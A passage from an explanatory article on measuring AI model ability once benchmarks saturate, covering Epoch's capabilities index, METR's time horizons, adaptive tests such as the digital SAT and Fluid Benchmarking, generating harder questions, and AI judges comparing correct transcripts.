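| Expected score of a model at 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| Standard error of the index from one score, model at 145 | 5 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the index from one score, model at 169 | 7 points | 11 points |

The steep benchmark measures models near its own level much more precisely, but the leading models much less precisely. By the same estimate, ten independent scores on benchmarks like WeirdML would give a model at 169 a standard error of about 2.3 points, or a 90% interval of nearly four points either side. Epoch's actual intervals depend on which benchmarks each model has taken, but the calculation shows why a lead of two or three points is hard to establish.

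The index needs a convention for full marks, as any test does, and Epoch treats a score of 100% as 99.9%. The equation predicts a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI for a model at about 178 on the index, and on WeirdML for a model at about 232. The gap between these figures comes from the slopes and the choice of 99.9%, and contains no information about the model that got full marks.

Epoch guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no index score, which is less misleading than a number based on the convention. To place it, Epoch would have to add harder benchmarks.

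Too few shared results can also weaken the link. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a third-party reference page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same method, because too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

### Measuring difficulty by the time people need

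METR, which evaluates AI models, avoids the need for shared models by timing people on the tasks. A model's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes human experts. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work for two hours.

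METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and takes an average of their times on successful attempts. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. Each model gets six attempts at every task, and METR then fits a curve to the results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve amounts to

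chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

This is close to the one-parameter model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But human time is an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. An increase in the time horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

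The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, which might affect the growth rate.

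### Models that solve most of METR's longest tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

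The range extends much further up than down because each doubling of the horizon adds fewer solved tasks than the one before. The table assumes a β of 1 and 19 tasks that each take people 16 hours.

| Time horizon | Expected number of the 19 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8.1 |
| 24 hours | 11.4 |
| 48 hours | 14.3 |
| 96 hours | 16.3 |
| 192 hours | 17.5 |

Doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours adds about three solved tasks, but doubling it from 96 to 192 adds only one, which could easily be luck. The positions of the longest tasks on the scale are also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

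METR's *February 2026 progress report* called its set of tasks nearly saturated, even though METR had just enlarged it. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. In March METR reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

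A precise horizon estimate above 16 hours from those tasks is therefore unreliable, but the results still give a lower bound. A model that solves most tasks of eight hours or more has a horizon of at least several hours on this kind of work.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, and the article describes their lengths as estimates. An error in those estimates would put the strongest models at the wrong point on the scale, however many tasks METR used.

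### Models with the same score and different abilities

METR's time horizon for GPT-5, about two hours and 17 minutes, hides large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who read the horizon as a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task would be wrong about most of them.

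The contrast was larger on the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's horizon for software is weak evidence of how long a task it could manage in another field.

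The Epoch index has the same limitation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on it, but Hong found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to represent uneven ability by giving every model four scores instead of one. Its authors had added human results to the index and found that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Four scores describe a model better, but estimating them takes more results per model, and the newest models have usually been tested on the fewest benchmarks.

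Even for a model with balanced abilities, the size of a gap on the index doesn't directly measure a real-world difference. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index's equation assumes that a five-point lead multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every level of the scale, about 1.5 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 2.9 on one with ARC-AGI's. The five points between Astra and Fable 5.2 may still make more or less difference to a user than five points between two much weaker models.

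## Adaptive tests and other ways to measure past the ceiling

Linking puts candidates on one scale after they have sat different tests. An adaptive test uses such a scale while the candidate is still working, so that earlier answers determine how hard the next question is. It needs a bank of questions whose difficulty the testers already know. A computer then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the candidate's ability from the answers so far.
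2. Choose the unused question that gives the most information at that ability.
3. Ask it, mark it and update the estimate.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough, or after a set number of questions.

In the one-parameter model, the most informative question is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.

### An adaptive test, question by question

Suppose the bank has a question at every tenth of a logit, and the testers know from earlier years that candidates' abilities average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The computer starts from that average because the answers alone give no finite estimate for a candidate who has got everything right so far.

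| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Right | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Wrong | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Right | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.7 | Right | 2.06 | 0.90 |

After each answer, the computer finds the most probable ability, given the answers so far and the starting assumption. Because the starting assumption has a standard deviation of 2, this is the ability at which the number of right answers minus the expected number equals a quarter of the ability. After a right answer to question 1, the estimate is 1.04, because a candidate at that ability has a 74% chance of getting the question right, and 1 − 0.74 is 0.26, a quarter of 1.04. The standard error is 1/√(information + 0.25), where the 0.25 represents the starting assumption. After five questions the information is 0.99, so the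 standard error is 0.90.

That result is still imprecise, but about a dozen more well-matched questions would bring the standard error down to 0.5, for a total of about 17. A fixed test with every question at difficulty 0 would need about 40 questions to measure this candidate as precisely.

The wrong answer to question 3 lowered the estimate, and the next two answers raised it again. Tier entry can't be corrected this way, because a pupil who gets every foundation question right still gets a 5. Even with core-plus-extension papers, someone must decide beforehand who attempts the extension. In an adaptive test, league tables and a teacher's impression of a pupil can't affect which questions the pupil sees.

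However, an adaptive test can't make up for what a school didn't teach. The computer could offer a question on vectors, but a foundation pupil who has never studied them would probably get it wrong.

An adaptive test also has a ceiling, set by the hardest question in its bank. If that question is at difficulty 3, a candidate at ability 5 will answer at least 88% of the questions correctly, and each answer will give less than half as much information about the candidate's ability as an answer to a well-matched question would. A larger bank can raise the ceiling, but a strong enough candidate will still reach it.

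### The easier route through the digital SAT

The SAT, an American university entrance test run by the non-profit College Board, adapts once in each of its two sections. More than 1.95 million students who finished school in 2026 took it, according to the College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100* (2026).

Each section has two parts, called modules. A mathematics module has 22 questions, of which 20 count towards the score, and a reading and writing module has 27, of which 25 count. The first module mixes easy, medium and hard questions. The testing app then estimates the student's ability and opens either a harder or an easier second module. The College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) explains that results from earlier tests do not affect the choice. The final score comes from a separate calculation that uses the answers to both modules.

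A test that adapted after every question could match questions to students more closely. But when a test adapts only between modules, students can go back and change answers, and can keep working if the internet connection fails. The College Board's *What is Digital SAT Adaptive Testing?* adds that the new test takes just over two hours, compared with three for the paper version.

Being sent to the easier second module limits a student's top score. A chart in the College Board's *How Are Scores Calculated?* shows that section scores can reach the maximum of 800 after the harder module. After the easier one, they stop a little above the College Board's benchmark for college readiness, which is 530 in mathematics and 480 in reading and writing. The chart gives no exact cap, but Applerouth, a test-preparation company, puts it at around 620 to 630.

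The College Board nevertheless tells students that the easier module will not put them at a disadvantage. It points out that a couple of wrong answers in the first module now rule out an 800, just as a couple of wrong answers ruled out a perfect score on the paper test. This is a fair answer to a student who wanted full marks, but it doesn't help one who starts badly and could have answered the harder questions in the second module.

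The questions alone can cause the cap, even if no rule limits the score. In the terms used for GCSE tiers, this is a question ceiling. Suppose the first module has 20 questions at difficulty 0, and the second has 20 at either −1 or 1. A student gets nine right in the first module and all 20 in the second. The student's most probable ability is 0.53 if the second module was the easier one and 1.53 if it was the harder one. The estimate is a full logit lower on the easier route because a weaker student could have answered all 20 of its questions correctly.

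Few students should lose much from taking the wrong route. In the same example, a student with an ability of 1 has less than a 1% chance of getting nine or fewer right in the first module. Most students on the wrong route will be close to the dividing line, where the two score ranges overlap, much as the GCSE mathematics tiers do at grades 4 and 5. Twenty answers given that morning are also more direct evidence than a teacher's forecast. But a student who was ill or distracted for the first half hour cannot move to the harder module afterwards, and Applerouth notes that score reports do not show which route a student took.

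### Fewer questions and steadier scores for AI models

An AI model doesn't need to go back and check its answers, so researchers can adapt the test after every question. Hofmann and colleagues do this in Fluid Benchmarking. They first used data from 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. At each step, the computer picks the question that gives the most information at the new model's estimated ability, which favours questions with high discrimination.

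The researchers tested Fluid Benchmarking on six language models, using between 61 and 94 published versions of each from different stages of training. The questions came from six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with the usual practice of asking a random sample of questions and reporting the percentage correct.

| Measure, averaged over the tests | Random, 10 questions | Fluid, 10 questions | Random, 500 questions | Fluid, 500 questions |
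|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a similar benchmark (places) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation from one stage of training to the next | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| How steadily the score rose during training (1 is perfectly steady) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Ten adaptive questions did nearly as well as 500 random ones. On MMLU, the adaptive questions predicted ranks more accurately, and their results fluctuated less.

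Hofmann and colleagues also scored randomly chosen questions with item response theory to find out where the gains came from. With ten questions, the new scoring alone reduced the error in predicted rank from 20.0 places to 14.1, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 10.1. With 500 questions, the new scoring did not reduce fluctuation, so the whole improvement came from adaptive selection.

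The number of questions needed to measure a model also depends on its level. In one test on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped asking questions once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 halfway through. A fixed-length test would have used more questions than necessary early on or been less precise later.

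The third measure is meant to capture saturation. In the last 30% of its training, OLMo2-7B's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on the adaptive test kept rising. This suggests Fluid Benchmarking can detect progress that plain accuracy misses. But the measure assumes more training always makes a model better. Most of the models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and were not close to full marks on most of these benchmarks. The experiment is therefore evidence that adaptive testing delays saturation, but it doesn't show how well the method would separate today's best models.

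Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty questions. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 when Fluid Benchmarking chose the questions. Faulty questions are usually poor at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, so the computer rarely selects them.

This protection probably weakens near the top of the bank. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that every question none of the 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model would quickly reach these questions, and the computer would have no basis for choosing among them. Some may be only slightly harder than the questions the old models solved, and others may have the wrong answer key, as many FrontierMath problems did. Testers have to re-estimate the difficulties by giving newer models many of the questions that an adaptive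 test was supposed to let them skip.

### Comparing models that saw different questions

Anyone can compare two models on a fixed benchmark by counting their right answers. That count is almost useless to an outsider in an adaptive test, because a strong model and a weak one may each get about half of their questions right. Likewise, two students with the same number of right answers on the SAT can get different scores. A reader has to trust the testers' estimates of difficulty, or be able to check them.

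In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) make such checks easier. They wrote 820 problems for Meta, kept 205 private, and published the other 615 with estimates of each problem's difficulty and discrimination. Other researchers can use these estimates to place a new model on the same scale, even if it attempts only some of the problems.

Their scoring also helps when a model returns no usable answer. GPT-5.4 failed to return one 2.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, which pulled its average score below its score at the next setting down. Patel and colleagues attribute these failures to technical problems and treat the answers as missing instead of wrong, which makes the highest setting score higher again. Treating them as missing is reasonable if the failures had nothing to do with whether the model could solve the problem, but too generous if the model tended to run out of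 tokens on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

### Writing questions where a model starts to fail

A question bank that has run out of hard questions needs new ones. BenchFill adds questions in the gaps between existing ones, while *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) adds them beyond the end of the scale. Its method, dynamic boundary evaluation, looks for questions that a particular model passes about half the time.

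The researchers built separate question banks for four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when the user argues against it. Nine reference models attempted each question up to 40 times. They kept a question if at least one of the nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 questions per bank.

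A new model first takes an adaptive test from the existing bank. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program writes new questions for it. The program starts with a plain request and adds up to three complications, such as a word limit or a role for the model to play. It gives each question a reward of

reward = 1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

A question that the model passes half the time earns a reward of 1, one that it passes 80% of the time earns 0.4, and one that it always passes earns 0. The program then favours requests and complications that have earned high rewards. Finally, the nine reference models attempt the new questions, which places the questions on the existing scale.

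Wang and colleagues first ran the search on the reference models. Stronger models received harder questions, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 across the four banks. The search was less accurate for some models. On harmful requests, for example, the questions it generated for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were too easy, with a predicted pass rate of 83% instead of 50%.

They then tested five models from other families. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and bank, the model was outside the range of the reference models. The researchers report results with new questions for six of these, and the table shows three. It lists each ability twice, once from the short adaptive test and once from the whole bank.

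| Model and bank | Range of the nine reference models | Before new questions: short test, whole bank | After new questions: short test, whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91, 3.60 | 3.12, 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76, 2.19 | 2.80, 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sticking to a correct answer | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78, 3.13 | 2.35, 2.96 |

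Across all six combinations, the average gap between the two estimates fell from about 0.68 logits to 0.31. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement is automatic because both later estimates use the same new questions.

In the last row of the table, the short test underestimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It placed the model at 1.78, within the range of the reference models, while the whole bank placed it at 3.13, well above them. If the short test alone had been used to decide whether to write harder questions, this model might never have received any, which would be the same kind of mistake as entering a strong pupil for the foundation tier.

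The method also depends on weaker models to place the new questions. The strongest reference model on harmful requests is at 1.05, so it should pass a question of difficulty 3.2 about 10% of the time, or four times in 40. At difficulty 6, it would pass less than 1% of the time, and all nine models would usually fail every attempt. Their results would show only that the question was very hard. To extend the scale that far, the researchers would need stronger reference models.

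None of the nine models is a leading one, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Other AI models also write and mark many of the questions, and repeating an attempt 40 times does not correct for a marker that makes the same mistake every time. Adding complications may suit instructions and arguments better than mathematics, because a strict word limit makes a question harder without testing more advanced mathematics.

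### Telling correct answers apart

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies something like a history examiner's discrimination by outcome to AI models that all get a question right. It uses the full transcripts of the models' work, including their reasoning and tool use, to predict how well the models would do on harder questions.

They simulated saturation with results from late 2025 and early 2026. For each half-year, they called a question saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to use only correct transcripts from these questions to predict the ability of 16 newer models on the remaining ones. The questions covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

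The best method was pairwise judging. An AI judge reads two correct transcripts for the same question and decides which came from the more capable model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, in case it tends to favour whichever comes first. The researchers use comparisons between older models, whose abilities they already know, to work out how to convert the judge's preferences into an ability estimate.

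The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, since a saturated score can't separate the new models. Its average squared error was 1.37. Pairwise judging reduced this to 0.26, which lowers the typical error on the ability scale from 1.2 to 0.5. Judging one transcript at a time gave a squared error of 1.01. A method based on simple features such as length gave 0.86, so the pairwise judge was not just rewarding longer answers.

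| Domain | Baseline's error | Pairwise judge's error | Judge's error as a share of the baseline's: 3 strongest older models solved every question | 6 strongest solved every question | All models, old and new, solved every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 51% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 63% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 11% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 31% | 40% |
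| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 32% | 49% |

The advantage was largest in coding and cybersecurity, the only areas where it was statistically significant. Models work through these tasks in many steps, so two successful attempts can look very different. A correct answer to a science question is often short and gives the judge less to compare.

Under the main definition, weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" questions. The last column covers complete saturation, where every model solved every question. In that case, the judge's overall error was about half the baseline's. In science the judge did slightly worse than the baseline, though that figure is very uncertain. Stricter definitions remove from the saturated set the questions on which strong and weak solutions differ most. Adding those questions to the set that measures true ability also brings the new models closer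 to the old ones and makes the baseline harder to beat.

The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. The researchers estimate that the average coding ability of the models they tested rose by at least one unit in each half-year. Adding the usual improvement to the baseline would have removed much of its error without using any transcripts. But in coding, the judge seems to have done more than add the usual improvement, since its error of 0.14 is well below the spread among the new models.

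Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem because the developers of many leading models don't release that reasoning. Pairwise judging without it still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading more transcripts did not always help, since a judge with a consistent bias repeats it on every pair.

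The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which in early 2025 were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judges were older models that did not reason at length. They underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, so their estimates missed most of the jump in ability. The average squared error for these models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.
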